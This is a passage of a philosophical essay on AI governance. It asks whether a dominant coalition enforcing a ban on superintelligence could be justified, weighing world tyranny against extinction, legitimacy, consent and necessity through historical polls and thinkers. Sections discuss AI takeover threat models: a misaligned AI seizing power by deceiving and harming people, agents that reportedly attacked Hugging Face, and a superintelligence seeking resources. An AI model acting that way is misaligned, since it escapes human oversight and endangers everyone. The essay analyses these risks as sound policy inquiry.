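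The nuclear monopoly was also fairly safe for the United States, because building more bombs made the country stronger without creating anything that could take over its government. A coalition that raced to superintelligence would not have that safety, so if Russell's argument supports any coalition, it supports one that enforces a ban.

The comparison may also understate what an AI lead could do. An AI can be copied onto as many chips as its owner has and can help design its successor, whereas bombs had to be built one at a time and did not help anyone build better ones. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses the American monopoly as a missed chance to form a singleton, and argues that an AI with a decisive advantage might be less hesitant than a human government. Bauschard's doubts about AI dominance fit the 1940s better, because the atomic bomb did not make up for America's shortage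 of working bombers and of troops in Europe.

Finally, after Hiroshima everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do. Even Russell and Stalin, who disagreed about almost everything else, agreed that it was important. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so governments that are asked to ban one have to act on arguments that many experts dispute.

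## Whether being ruled by one power could be worse than extinction

In 1948 Russell called submission to the Soviet Union unthinkable, even though the alternative was atomic war. Most Americans seemed to agree in October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, when Gallup asked them to choose between "fighting an all-out nuclear war or living under communist rule". Goldberg (2014) reports in *Crisis at Home*, a history thesis on American opinion that year, that 81 per cent chose war and 6 per cent chose communist rule.

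Britons answered very differently when Gallup asked them during the Berlin crisis whether they would rather be "Red than dead", a question that the American magazine Time called loaded. Thirty-one per cent chose communism, 21 per cent chose nuclear war and 48 per cent refused to answer. Because the wording differed from the American poll's and so many Britons refused to answer, the figures are a poor guide to how far the two countries disagreed.

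Neither poll shows that people preferred extinction. Some months after the Cuban missile crisis, Gallup asked Americans about their own chances of living through an all-out nuclear war. Five per cent thought their chances were very good, 37 per cent put them at "just 50-50" and 52 per cent thought them poor. Many of the people who chose war in 1961 probably pictured a terrible gamble that their country would survive. Some may also have thought it disloyal to tell a stranger they would accept communism. *The Shadow Of Death*, a chapter on American attitudes during the Cuban crisis, describes the popular image of nuclear war as part fact and part science fiction. Although many people said they would choose war, Goldberg notes that only 7 per cent told Gallup in September 1961 that they had made plans to protect their homes.

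### How bad people think extinction is

Psychologists have since asked people about extinction directly. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. They then asked a larger British sample to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised an earlier version of the question, thought it was greater between the second and third, because only extinction destroys the whole future.

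Only 23 per cent of the British participants agreed with Parfit. The share rose to 47 per cent when the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them, and to 50 per cent when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences. It reached 77 per cent when participants read about a future without war, crime or depression that humanity would enjoy if it survived. Americans showed a similar pattern, with 19 per cent agreeing at first and 67 per cent after reading about this future.

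Schubert and colleagues compared extinction with near-extinction but did not ask about tyranny, so their results don't show whether people would choose tyranny over extinction. The results do suggest that many people think of extinction mainly as a very large number of deaths, and mind it more when the future they would lose is a good one. Someone who expected only tyranny might mind extinction less.

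In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), between 66 and 70 per cent of American and Chinese participants said extinction within a century would be bad, fewer than 10 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Some people on internet forums about AI risk oppose strict controls partly because they fear totalitarian government. Their comments don't show how common this fear is, and someone can fear tyranny without preferring extinction to it.

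A dominant coalition also need not be a tyranny. If it forbade superintelligence and otherwise left people alone, an Indonesian would lose her say over one technology and keep nearly everything else. It would be very strange to prefer everyone's death to that. The comparison is harder if the coalition turned into a brutal world government that nobody could remove. People have at least five reasons for ranking such a government below extinction, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

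### More suffering than good

The economist Bryan Caplan says in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, even though totalitarianism can seem less serious because it leaves survivors. He notes that about three quarters of Cambodia's population survived the Khmer Rouge, which he considers the totalitarian regime with the highest death rate. *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, a 2017 report from the Global Priorities Project, a policy group in Oxford, likewise says that a long future under a particularly brutal global totalitarian state could arguably be worse than extinction.

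Rule by one power could be worse than extinction if life under it contained more misery than happiness. A world without people would contain neither, while every further year of the regime would make the total worse. How bad the future would be then depends on how cruel the regime is and how long it lasts.

Suppose humanity can otherwise expect 10,000 more years, and a year of tyranny is as bad as a year of freedom is good. A 200-year tyranny followed by freedom would mean 200 bad years and 9,800 good ones, which is far better than extinction. The tyranny would have to last more than 5,000 years to be worse than extinction. If a year of tyranny is ten times as bad as a free year is good, that threshold falls to about 900 years.

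Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and the Soviet Union 69, but extinction is permanent, so nothing that happens afterwards can make up for it. Caplan's comparison needs a regime that lasts far longer than any totalitarian state has, and whether advanced AI would make such a regime possible is a separate question. This objection to Caplan works only for people who care about later generations, because a liberation in two hundred years would matter little to someone who cares only about those alive today.

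Most people who have lived under tyrannies have not preferred death. In Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China, people went on marrying, having children and doing what they could to stay alive. This is good evidence about ordinary life in a dictatorship but weaker evidence about the worst prisons and camps, since nobody can ask those who died there, and many prisoners could still hope for release. A permanent world tyranny might leave nobody with that hope. People also stay alive for their families, out of religious duty or from fear of dying, so wanting to go on living does not prove that a life contains more good than bad.

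It is also unclear why a ruler would want most of his subjects to be miserable. Past tyrants needed people to work and fight, which gave them some reason to keep their subjects fed. A ruler with advanced AI might not need anyone, and could neglect them or do worse. But he could also make everyone comfortable while giving up almost nothing. Caplan's argument is sound for a regime that is both very cruel and very long-lived, but most of the tyrannies a coalition might become would probably be milder or shorter-lived.

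### Wrongs and accidents

Someone who cares more about wrongs than about misfortunes could think tyranny worse than extinction caused by a failed experiment. An earthquake may kill more people than a murderer does, but only the murderer wrongs anybody. A tyranny wrongs its subjects every day, while extinction by accident might seem more like the earthquake.

But extinction through AI could wrong people even if it were an accident. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and OpenAI began work the same year. If a company that knew of such a danger went ahead and killed everyone, it would have risked about eight billion people's lives without asking them. It would have wronged them as a drunk driver wrongs the people he runs over, even though he never meant to hit them.

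The argument is also weak when the threat is a real accident. Suppose an asteroid were on course to destroy the Earth, and a group of states could deflect it only by seizing other countries' rockets. It would be absurd to let everyone die because the seizure would wrong the rockets' owners and an asteroid can't wrong anyone. The decision would be harder if the group seemed likely to go on ruling the world afterwards, but only because of what its rule would do to people.

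Most people think some acts are wrong even if they would prevent a greater harm. A surgeon, for example, may not kill one patient to give her organs to five others, although five deaths are worse than one. If creating a world tyranny is also such an act, that is a reason not to create it, but extinction could still be the worse outcome.

### A life without freedom

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers wrote *The Future of Mankind* (1958, English translation 1961) about the danger that the atom bomb would end human life and the danger that totalitarian rule would end the kind of life worth living. He hoped that people would escape both, and thought this would take a moral change in individuals as well as new treaties. But he did not think survival was the highest good, and he believed that in an extreme case people might be justified in risking humanity's existence for freedom.

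Jaspers had lived under totalitarian rule. The Nazis forced him out of his professorship. His wife was Jewish, and the couple kept poison ready, prepared to die rather than let the police deport her. American troops reached Heidelberg in the spring of 1945, about two weeks before the planned deportation. Yet he had also chosen to go on living and writing for twelve years under a government he hated, and surviving it allowed him to publish *The Future of Mankind*.

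One difficulty for Jaspers's view is that most people in history had no say in who ruled them, and a great many were serfs or slaves. Anyone who thinks life without political freedom is not worth having must think the same of their lives. Jaspers could answer that a medieval king mostly left villagers alone between harvests, whereas a totalitarian state tries to control all of life. That difference is real, but people under Stalin still fell in love, brought up children and kept secrets from the police. Anna Akhmatova's friends, for example, memorised her poems because keeping them on paper was too dangerous.

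A regime could take away everything Jaspers valued only by controlling what people think and want. His former student Hannah Arendt argued that the Nazi and Soviet camps attempted this by trying to destroy people's ability to start anything of their own accord. No government has achieved such control over a whole country, though constant AI surveillance and personalized propaganda might bring a future one closer. Jaspers's argument is therefore strongest for a tyranny nobody has yet lived under, so it is hard to be confident about what life under it would be like.

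### Hook against Russell

By 1958 Russell had changed his mind about submission. He wrote that if the only alternatives were communist domination and human extinction, domination would be "the lesser of two evils". Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist who had become a committed anti-communist, attacked this position in "A Foreign Policy for Survival", published in The New Leader on 7 April 1958. The argument went on until July, when the magazine printed Russell's "Freedom to Survive" alongside Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

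Russell's main point was that extinction would be permanent, whereas a communist world would probably change, as earlier tyrannies had softened or collapsed. Hook thought that some conditions would make survival not worth having. He also argued that a government that announces it will surrender rather than fight a nuclear war gives its enemy a strong reason to threaten one.

Hook also wanted to avoid nuclear war. In Partisan Review, Hook (1962) called it absurd to think that war and surrender were the only alternatives. The two sides were already living with a third, the balance of terror, which might last until they agreed on disarmament with proper controls. He warned that those who wanted the West to disarm alone might leave it "both Red and Dead".

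In the same article Hook explained why he did not expect a victorious communist government to fall as Hitler's had. Hitler's opponents could count on countries that were still free or still fighting him. A communist dictatorship sets up underground groups of its own to destroy the real ones. A government with the world's only nuclear weapons could also order a town to hand over its resistance fighters, and wipe out the town if it refused.

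The choice Hook and Russell argued about never arose. Nuclear deterrence held, and Soviet rule became less murderous after Stalin and ended in 1991. This gives only limited support to Russell's belief that communism would change, because Soviet citizens could compare their lives with those of people in richer and freer countries, and some could escape there, whereas under a world tyranny there would be nowhere else to go. Hook's reasons for doubting that resistance could succeed apply better to a dominant coalition than they did to the Soviet Union.

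His point about threats is less helpful here, because a readiness to die may deter a rival government but would not deter a superintelligence that had escaped control. It might still help a country negotiating with the coalition's founders. If Indonesia would rather risk AI catastrophe than obey rules it had no part in writing, the founders have a reason to let it help write them. But as with nuclear threats, both sides might refuse to give way until it was too late.

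### Who would be to blame

People who built a coalition that became a tyranny would have helped to cause it. If they had not built it and a reckless laboratory had destroyed humanity, most of the blame would belong to the laboratory. On this view, causing a disaster is in some way worse than failing to stop one.

In 1973 the English philosopher Bernard Williams described a traveller called Jim, who comes upon a captain about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, but he denied that the answer was obvious, because counting the lives saved ignores the fact that Jim would be the killer.

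The founders of a coalition would know much less than Jim, who can see the captives and the guns. They would be acting on a forecast that many experts dispute. If the forecast were wrong, they would be entirely responsible for a tyranny that saved nobody. They would therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence before acting than before, say, funding alignment research.

Responsibility is a weaker reason for governments to do nothing. A government has a duty to keep its citizens alive, and it is already involved if it lets its companies build dangerous systems. If the US government could have stopped an American company from destroying humanity and didn't, it would share the blame. Responsibility also matters mainly to the people who would bear it. A woman in Jakarta has no reason to prefer her own death to rule by one power just because American and Chinese officials would then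 be less to blame.

### What people can picture

Coleman and colleagues point out that people usually judge risks using experience, emotion and imagination, and that human extinction is unprecedented, abstract and vast. Dictatorship is more familiar, since nearly everyone has heard of Hitler and Stalin and millions of people remember living under a dictator.

Experiments suggest that people find extinction hard to weigh. In one American survey, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the highest priority of governments and society. In another, participants ranked eight problems, and extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order.

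Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 20 per cent, but it fell to 9.5 per cent among participants who had first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. When both groups then had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and problems such as health care and education, their answers were about the same. People may accept in principle that extinction would be enormously bad but not feel this when they make a choice. They may also think that money spent on hospitals is more certain to help.

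If people judge tyranny worse than extinction only because they can picture it better, they are making a mistake. This is hard to detect, because a vivid picture may also be accurate. Someone who grew up in a police state knows things about tyranny that someone who has only read about it does not. Most of the Americans Gallup questioned in 1961 had experienced neither communist rule nor nuclear war, so they knew both largely from reading and films. Extinction also becomes less abstract when people consider that those alive at the time would probably watch their children die.

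### Choosing for everyone

Choosing human extinction over tyranny is different from risking one's own life for freedom, which people often admire, because it also kills everyone who would have chosen to live. The 81 per cent of Americans who preferred nuclear war in 1961 were choosing for the 6 per cent who disagreed, for children who could not answer, and for people in countries that had no part in the conflict. *The Shadow Of Death* quotes the social critic Lewis Mumford, who in 1959 compared people who thought any country had the right to make such a decision to Captain Ahab in *Moby-Dick*, whose pursuit of a whale drowns nearly all of his crew.

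Tyranny also binds people who did not choose it, including everyone born into it later, but it leaves them more choices than extinction does. Those who would rather die than obey can still risk their lives resisting, and if enough of them succeed, their descendants may be free. Extinction leaves no choice to those who would have accepted tyranny in order to live. This difference would disappear only under a regime that made resistance impossible, which is also the kind of regime for which Caplan's and Jaspers's arguments are strongest.

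### Working the comparison

Gallup's respondents had to choose between two certain outcomes, whereas anyone deciding whether to create a dominant coalition would be choosing between different sets of probabilities. A simple calculation shows how much this difference matters.

Let free survival have a value of 1, extinction a value of 0 and tyranny a value of t. If t is 0.25, certain tyranny is as good as a one in four chance of free survival and otherwise extinction. If t is negative, tyranny is worse than extinction. Suppose that without a coalition the chance of free survival is 60 per cent and the chance of extinction is 40 per cent. The table shows three ways a coalition might change those chances. All the percentages are invented.

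| | Free survival | Extinction | Tyranny | The coalition is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Coalition turns some extinction into tyranny | 60% | 10% | 30% | t is above 0 |
| Coalition also turns some free survival into tyranny | 50% | 10% | 40% | t is above 0.25 |
| Coalition turns some extinction into free survival | 70% | 10% | 20% | t is above −0.5 |

If the coalition leaves the chance of free survival at 60 per cent, whether to support it depends only on whether tyranny is better than extinction. If that chance falls to 50 per cent, someone who thinks tyranny is slightly better than extinction, with a t of 0.2, should still oppose the coalition. If it rises to 70 per cent, someone who thinks tyranny is clearly worse than extinction, with a t of −0.3, should support it. People who agree about which outcome is worse can therefore disagree about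 the coalition because they disagree about the chances.

Uncertainty about t also matters, because a modest chance of a terrible tyranny can outweigh a large chance of an ordinary one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the tyranny would be dull and bearable, with a value of 0.5, and a 20 per cent chance that it would be the kind of regime Caplan describes, so cruel and long that its value is −3. The average is −0.2, so the coalition that leaves free survival at 60 per cent would make the expected outcome worse.

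On the other hand, the first row probably makes the world without a coalition look better than it is, since it includes no chance of tyranny. Scher and colleagues fear that a few people might control an aligned superintelligence, which is a reason to include one. Suppose the chances without a coalition are instead 50 per cent free survival, 40 per cent extinction and 10 per cent tyranny. Then the coalition in the third row, with 50, 10 and 40 per cent, has the same chance of free survival and is better whenever t is above 0.

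The calculation leaves out rights and responsibility. Someone might set t at 0.5, which favours all three coalitions, and still believe that nobody may expose other people to a 30 or 40 per cent chance of tyranny without their agreement. The calculation also omits Jim's reluctance to become a killer. Using one value of t for everybody hides who would suffer, because life under the coalition might be tolerable for a citizen of a founding member and dreadful for a dissident in a country it had occupied.

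### If the alternative is rule by machines

So far the comparison has treated AI catastrophe as extinction, but people could also survive under the permanent rule of AI systems. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford research group Forethought, thought it plausible that a person seizing the world with AI's help would be worse than an AI seizing it for itself. He made this comparison in "Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover" (2025), which he presented as rough notes.

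Davidson begins by comparing ordinary humans with ordinary AIs. People often fall short of their own moral standards, partly because evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life sometimes still does. AI developers can choose which behaviour to reward, and can monitor an AI far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. The chatbots of early 2025 were already more patient, honest and unselfish than most people. Davidson therefore expects an AI of roughly human ability to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

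But neither an AI nor a person who seized power would be average. The AI's takeover would show that its training had failed, at least in teaching it not to deceive and harm people, and its values might be alien to humans. People who try to seize the world tend to be unusually ruthless. The comparison is therefore between a badly trained AI and a would-be dictator, and Davidson argues that it is not obvious which is preferable.

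Good behaviour in conversation is limited evidence of what an AI would do with power. OpenAI had presumably trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face to be helpful and harmless too. MIRI would also deny that a misaligned superintelligence might rule people tolerably, since it expects such a system to seek the resources people need to survive. For anyone who agrees with MIRI, AI takeover practically means extinction, so Davidson's comparison changes little.

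How good tyranny by humans must be to justify the risk of it depends on whether AI rulers might let people live. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a good future 1, tyranny by humans t, and AI catastrophe a on average. If a coalition changes the chances of a good future, AI catastrophe and tyranny from 60, 40 and 0 per cent to 50, 10 and 40 per cent, it is an improvement only if t is above 0.25 + 0.75a. If life under AI rulers would sometimes be decent and a is 0.2, t must be above 0.4. If the AIs might keep people alive in misery and a is −0.2, t need only be above 0.1.

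Human rulers might be crueller than AI ones in some respects, since an AI indifferent to people would have no wish to humiliate them or take revenge. They might also be kinder, because most of them have friends and children and enjoy some of the same things as their subjects. A coalition of several governments would probably also be harder for one vengeful person to control than the takeover Davidson has in mind. His worry applies most directly to an entente that won the race and used superintelligence to police everyone else, because its leaders would have the tool his dictator needs. Nobody would have superintelligence while an enforced halt lasted.

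## Who could have the right to such power

A dominant coalition might prevent AI catastrophe, never abuse its strength and leave nearly everyone better off, and still have no right to rule the people outside it. Similarly, a stranger who moves into a family's house has no right to run it, even if he manages the family's money well. Philosophers call the right to rule legitimacy, and treat it as separate from whether the ruler's decisions are good.

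### Why a kind master is still a master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave an influential account of what is wrong with such rule in his book *Republicanism* (1997). He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. Pettit rejects the common view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, because it would count a slave as free if her master never gave an order. The master could still start giving orders tomorrow, so she has to keep him in a good mood and watch what she says.

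One person can interfere with another without dominating them. In one of Pettit's examples, a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. If he asks for it at midnight and she refuses, she interferes with him, but on terms that he set and can change. Pettit thinks a state can be like the friend if its citizens share equally in controlling it.

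Indonesia would be like the drinker if it joined a ban with an equal vote and the right to leave. Outside the coalition, it would be closer to the slave. Even if the coalition never cut off Indonesia's chip supply or sent aircraft, Indonesian ministers would know that it could. They might vote with coalition members at the United Nations, or favour those countries' companies when granting mining licences, even if no one had threatened them.

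Several states could already do Indonesia great harm, so the coalition would add to existing domination. Indonesians also have no control over the companies building advanced AI. Pettit's idea doesn't fit those companies well, because domination is a power to interfere deliberately, and MIRI mainly fears an accident. But a company that built an obedient superintelligence would dominate everyone on Earth. Someone who cares about non-domination therefore has reason both to want those companies restrained and to worry about who restrains them.

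### Three objections to a world state

The best-known warning against a single world power is in Immanuel Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant preferred separate states, despite the danger of war, to one power that absorbed the rest. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, leading to a "soulless despotism" that finally collapses into anarchy. The peace of despotism, he wrote, lies "on the graveyard of freedom". He wanted peace to come instead from a balance between vigorously competing states.

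Scholars disagree about what Kant objected to in a world state. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), reads him as opposing only a world state created by force. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* replies that a violent beginning cannot be the whole problem, since Kant accepts that most states began violently and does not call them all despotic. On either reading, Kant would object to a coalition that gained dominance by conquest. If Kleingeld is right, Kant might have accepted one that states joined freely.

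Kant proposed a federation that would grow around a powerful republic as other states chose to join. This is quite close to the coalition Amodei described in June 2026. But Kant's federation would keep the peace without subjecting its members to common laws backed by force, and it would have nothing like Amodei's "stick" for states that stayed out.

The American philosopher John Rawls agreed with Kant in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom. He still thought there should be limits on what states may do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, most liberal theorists want international institutions with enough authority to impose such limits.

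Hannah Arendt's objection came partly from experience. Jewish refugees in the 1930s and 1940s struggled to find a country that would take them, and she reached the United States only by getting an illegal visa in Marseille, as *Arendt's Solidarity* recounts. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) she argued that people who lose their citizenship lose the only community willing to protect their rights. If all of humanity belonged to one political organisation, anyone it expelled would have nowhere to go. She thought a world majority might even decide democratically that humanity would be better off without some of its members. In a later essay on Jaspers, she called a single power with all the world's means of violence "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny".

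The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes a related argument about ordinary politics. People who dislike their government can "vote with their feet" by moving to another country, which gives governments some reason to treat them well. A global state would remove that reason.

These objections are weaker against a coalition that deals only with AI. The political theorist Robert Goodin thinks critics of a single all-powerful world government are attacking something that nobody proposes any more. A dissident could still flee from one country to another, because the coalition would not run either of them. But an inspector who revealed that the coalition was misusing its powers might find that no government wanted to shelter her, because they all depended on the coalition for chips. In that respect she would be in the position Arendt feared, although nobody could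 flee from an AI catastrophe either.

### The case for acting without permission

In the same book, Kant also gives an argument for the other side. He says that a man who lives near me but shares no law with me is a constant threat, even if he has not yet harmed me, so I may force him either to accept a shared law or to leave the neighbourhood. A laboratory that might destroy humanity threatens everyone wherever it is, so moving it would not remove the threat. On this reasoning, anyone it endangers may force it to accept rules.

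Kant did not think states had the right to force each other in this way, because each already has a lawful constitution. That may have been reasonable in 1795, when a state's laws mostly dealt with the dangers its people posed to one another. If a laboratory in Bandung could kill people in Peru, Indonesian law would protect the Peruvians only if Indonesia chose to enforce it.

A more familiar version of the argument appeals to self-defence. People don't need a drunk driver's permission to take his keys. Nobody has asked the public whether AI companies may endanger it, and a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Those who want to stop the companies would also be acting without consent, but stopping someone from endangering others is normally easier to justify than endangering them.

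This argument permits too much if expected deaths are all that counts. Suppose a strike on a data centre would kill ten guards. A one in a hundred million chance that the centre would cause extinction amounts to 80 expected deaths, so the strike would seem justified. Nobody can estimate such a small probability, and any government could claim it about any rival. A right of self-defence therefore needs a standard of evidence that people besides the attacker can check. The attacker must also count the deaths that might follow if the target fought back.

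The argument is also weaker against people who threaten nobody. A ban would stop the dangerous laboratory, but it might also deny an Indonesian patient a medicine that a larger AI model could have helped find. The coalition would have to defend that harm on grounds of necessity, the idea that an emergency can excuse an act that would otherwise be wrong.

International law recognises necessity in narrow terms. In March 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. When attempts to save it failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the United Nations General Assembly, later cited the case. Its 2001 articles on state responsibility set these conditions:

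- The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger.
- It must not seriously damage an essential interest of another state or of the international community.
- A state that helped to cause the danger cannot plead necessity.
- Necessity can never excuse aggression.

The third condition is awkward for the likely founders of a coalition, because American and Chinese companies have done the most to create the danger. Indonesia, which has done little to create it, would have a better legal claim to stop a data centre in Texas but no means of doing so. Morally, the condition seems too strict. Someone who starts a fire has a greater duty than anyone else to put it out, even if that means breaking down a neighbour's door, but they should pay for the door and not profit from the fire. Similarly, founders could justify a ban more easily if they accepted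 it themselves and compensated the countries that it harmed.

### Soares's answer

Soares of MIRI defended action by a much smaller group in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He was discussing a pivotal act, a single action by one AI project that stops every other project from causing a catastrophe. People had often asked him whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over the future.

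Soares preferred a competent worldwide collaboration but did not expect one, so he thought the task would fall to whoever could do it. He agreed that it would be wrong for such a group to decide how the future should go. He pointed out that if the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago, everyone since would have had to live by them. He therefore thought the group should end the immediate danger from AI, then pass the larger questions to some healthy process that leaves room for moral progress.

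Soares was fairly confident that the second step would go well, because once nobody could destroy the world at short notice, humanity could take as long as it needed. He also thought people able to solve alignment would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that such people would tend to see why they should hand over power. The serious alignment researchers he knew were all trying to avoid imposing their own values. In a footnote, he guessed that a future based on what he would want after ideal reflection would differ little, if at all, from one based on what all of humanity would want.

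This is a good answer to the fear that the group would impose its own tastes, but it does not answer Pettit, because the people outside the group would be relying on its members' good character, just as a slave relies on her master's. The group would also decide when the danger was over and which process was healthy enough to take charge. Soares's guess that his considered wishes match everyone else's may be right, but other people have no way to check it, and a sincere dictator might believe the same.

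Leaving the future open is also a value judgment. One commenter pointed out that it allows for the possibility of torture, and that permanently abolishing suffering would mean imposing one view of what matters. Soares could reply that later generations could abolish suffering themselves, though they might choose not to.

Another commenter thought it too early to give up on international agreement. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, answered that AI might go from matching the best scientists to surpassing them within about a year, as it had with Go players, while most plans for governing it seemed to need fifty years. The commenter replied that fifty years was too pessimistic, because the main ideas behind nuclear deterrence dated from around 1960 and by 1972 the superpowers had agreed to limits on nuclear arms and a treaty banning biological weapons. The commenter added that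 two governments could often negotiate an arms treaty with inspections in under five years. This disagreement affects whether a small group has the right to act, because a single project cannot claim that it had no alternative if states have time to reach an agreement.

### An emergency that does not end

Necessity works best as a defence of short acts. Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon* for a few days and claimed no lasting authority over Liberian ships. The Commission's articles require a state to resume its obligations once an emergency has passed. Rawls allowed that a country facing a "supreme emergency" might temporarily do things that are normally forbidden. He thought this might have justified Britain's bombing of German cities when it stood alone after the fall of France, but that the bombing of Dresden in 1945 came far too late.

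The AI emergency might not pass, and the halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades. A supporter could argue that the permission should last as long as the danger does, because the reason for granting it would still apply.

That seems correct about the ban, but it doesn't settle who may control it. An emergency excuses leaving people out of a decision when there is no time to consult them. If the founders had three months to stop a dangerous project, they could defend acting before Indonesia had debated it. After twenty years, Indonesia would have had time for that debate. The danger might still justify forbidding superintelligence, but it would no longer justify giving only the founders a vote.

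Founders might answer that more voters would make the ban unworkable, since a council of 190 states that decided by consensus would agree on almost nothing. This is a fair objection to consensus, but a much weaker one to giving outsiders a few seats or letting a large majority change the rules. A founder could make it necessary to exclude others by threatening to leave if they got a vote, but it should not be able to justify the exclusion that way.

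An emergency mandate would need an end date, and the coalition's founders would have to seek wider agreement before renewing it. They might not give up power on that date, even if they ought to.

### What people say they would accept

If the founders asked the world for permission, they might get a friendlier answer than many scholars assume. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports an online survey of about 42,000 people in 17 countries, most of them questioned between 2018 and 2021. The 17 countries held 54 per cent of the world's population and included the United States, China, India, Russia, Indonesia, Egypt and Kenya.

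Ghassim and Pauli randomly assigned people to groups and described a different world government to each. One group heard only that it would be a world government. Another heard that it would be democratic, with people everywhere represented "through free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". A third heard that it would have the right and the power to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. Some groups heard the second and third descriptions together, and in 2021 some heard a version about the coronavirus pandemic. People answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

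| World government described as | Support, counting each country equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| For global issues | 66% | 69% |
| For issues like the pandemic (ten countries) | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and for global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and for issues like the pandemic (ten countries) | 72% | 74% |

Majorities in 11 of the 17 countries opposed a world government when no details were given. Majorities in 16 countries supported one that was both democratic and limited to global issues. Support for this version was at least 75 per cent in Indonesia, among the highest, and 56 per cent in Russia. The United States was the only country where a majority, 55 per cent, opposed it, and 70 per cent of Americans opposed the version without details. Support tended to be higher in countries that were poorer,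 less free, less powerful or more populous. People may expect a world government to shift influence from strong countries to weak ones.

This is a problem for both coalition plans, since each needs the one country whose people were most opposed. Neither plan offers Indonesians what they supported. The most popular versions of the government would let them vote, and nobody asked whether they would accept a few powerful states ruling without them. Still, limiting the government's purpose raised support almost as much as making it democratic did, and adding democracy to the limited version raised support by only three percentage points. Many people may care about what a global authority does at least as much as how much say they have in it, though they may also have assumed they would have a say.

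Nothing was at stake for the people who answered, so real support might be lower. *Public International Redistribution in High Income Countries* (2025) describes experiments in the United States and four Western European countries on a similar proposal, a global climate scheme that would cost those countries money. In one test, people reported only how many items on a list they supported, which let them hide their view of the scheme. Support was about the same as when researchers asked directly. This is some evidence that people mean what they say about such schemes, but a real campaign with opponents and advertising could still change many minds.

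Demand for a new authority may also be lower than the table suggests. In another study of 17 countries, *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, Ghassim found that most people did not consider current global governance highly undemocratic.

### Whose agreement would be enough

Answering a poll does not authorise anyone to act, so poll results do not amount to consent. A coalition could claim real authority on at least three grounds.

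The ordinary standard in international law is the consent of states, which is easy to check because a government has either signed or not. A dominant coalition fails this standard for every country it rules that hasn't joined. Countries that join may also have little choice. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty that a state signs under the threat of force but has no such rule for economic pressure, so Indonesia's signature would count even if Indonesia signed only to keep its supply of chips. A dictator's signature is even weaker evidence of what his people would accept. Requiring every state's consent would also let a single government keep the whole world in danger by refusing.

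Asking individuals for their consent would avoid relying on a dictator's signature. No worldwide election has ever been held, but governments could hold national referendums on a ban, at least in countries with honest elections. Unanimity would be impossible, and even if 72 per cent of humanity supported a coalition, more than two billion people would live under a power they had not chosen. Democracies accept this at home, where the losers of one vote can hope to win the next. A single referendum on a permanent ban would give the losers no such hope, so individual consent seems to require regular votes.

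The last standard is what the people who would do worst under the coalition could reasonably accept. It resembles the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's test, under which an act is wrong if it breaks every set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Kant similarly held that a free person need obey only laws she could have agreed to. He added that nobody may bind another person by a law that does not also bind himself.

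If the danger is large, a poor woman in a country outside the coalition has little reason to reject a ban on superintelligence, because it would probably save her life while denying her something she never had. She could reasonably reject a coalition that forbade her country to build dangerous systems while its members went on building them. This is a serious problem for the entente and a smaller one for the enforced halt. She could also object to losing useful medical AI without compensation, or to having no voice after the first emergency, because the founders could fix both while sacrificing little. If the danger is only one in a thousand, she could reasonably reject much more.

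This standard protects outsiders without letting one government's refusal block a ban. Its weakness is that nobody has to ask them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to such arguments on the grounds that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", and founders could easily persuade themselves that the woman would agree to whatever suited them. They could reduce that risk by letting countries outside the coalition choose a panel that can judge its terms and send them back for renegotiation.

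## Whether the power would become permanent tyranny

A panel chosen by outsiders could send back the coalition's terms only as long as the founders chose to obey it. If they stopped obeying, people would have to wait for the coalition to fall or soften. Most tyrannies so far have done so within a lifetime or two, but advanced AI might remove the causes of such changes.

### What has ended tyrannies so far

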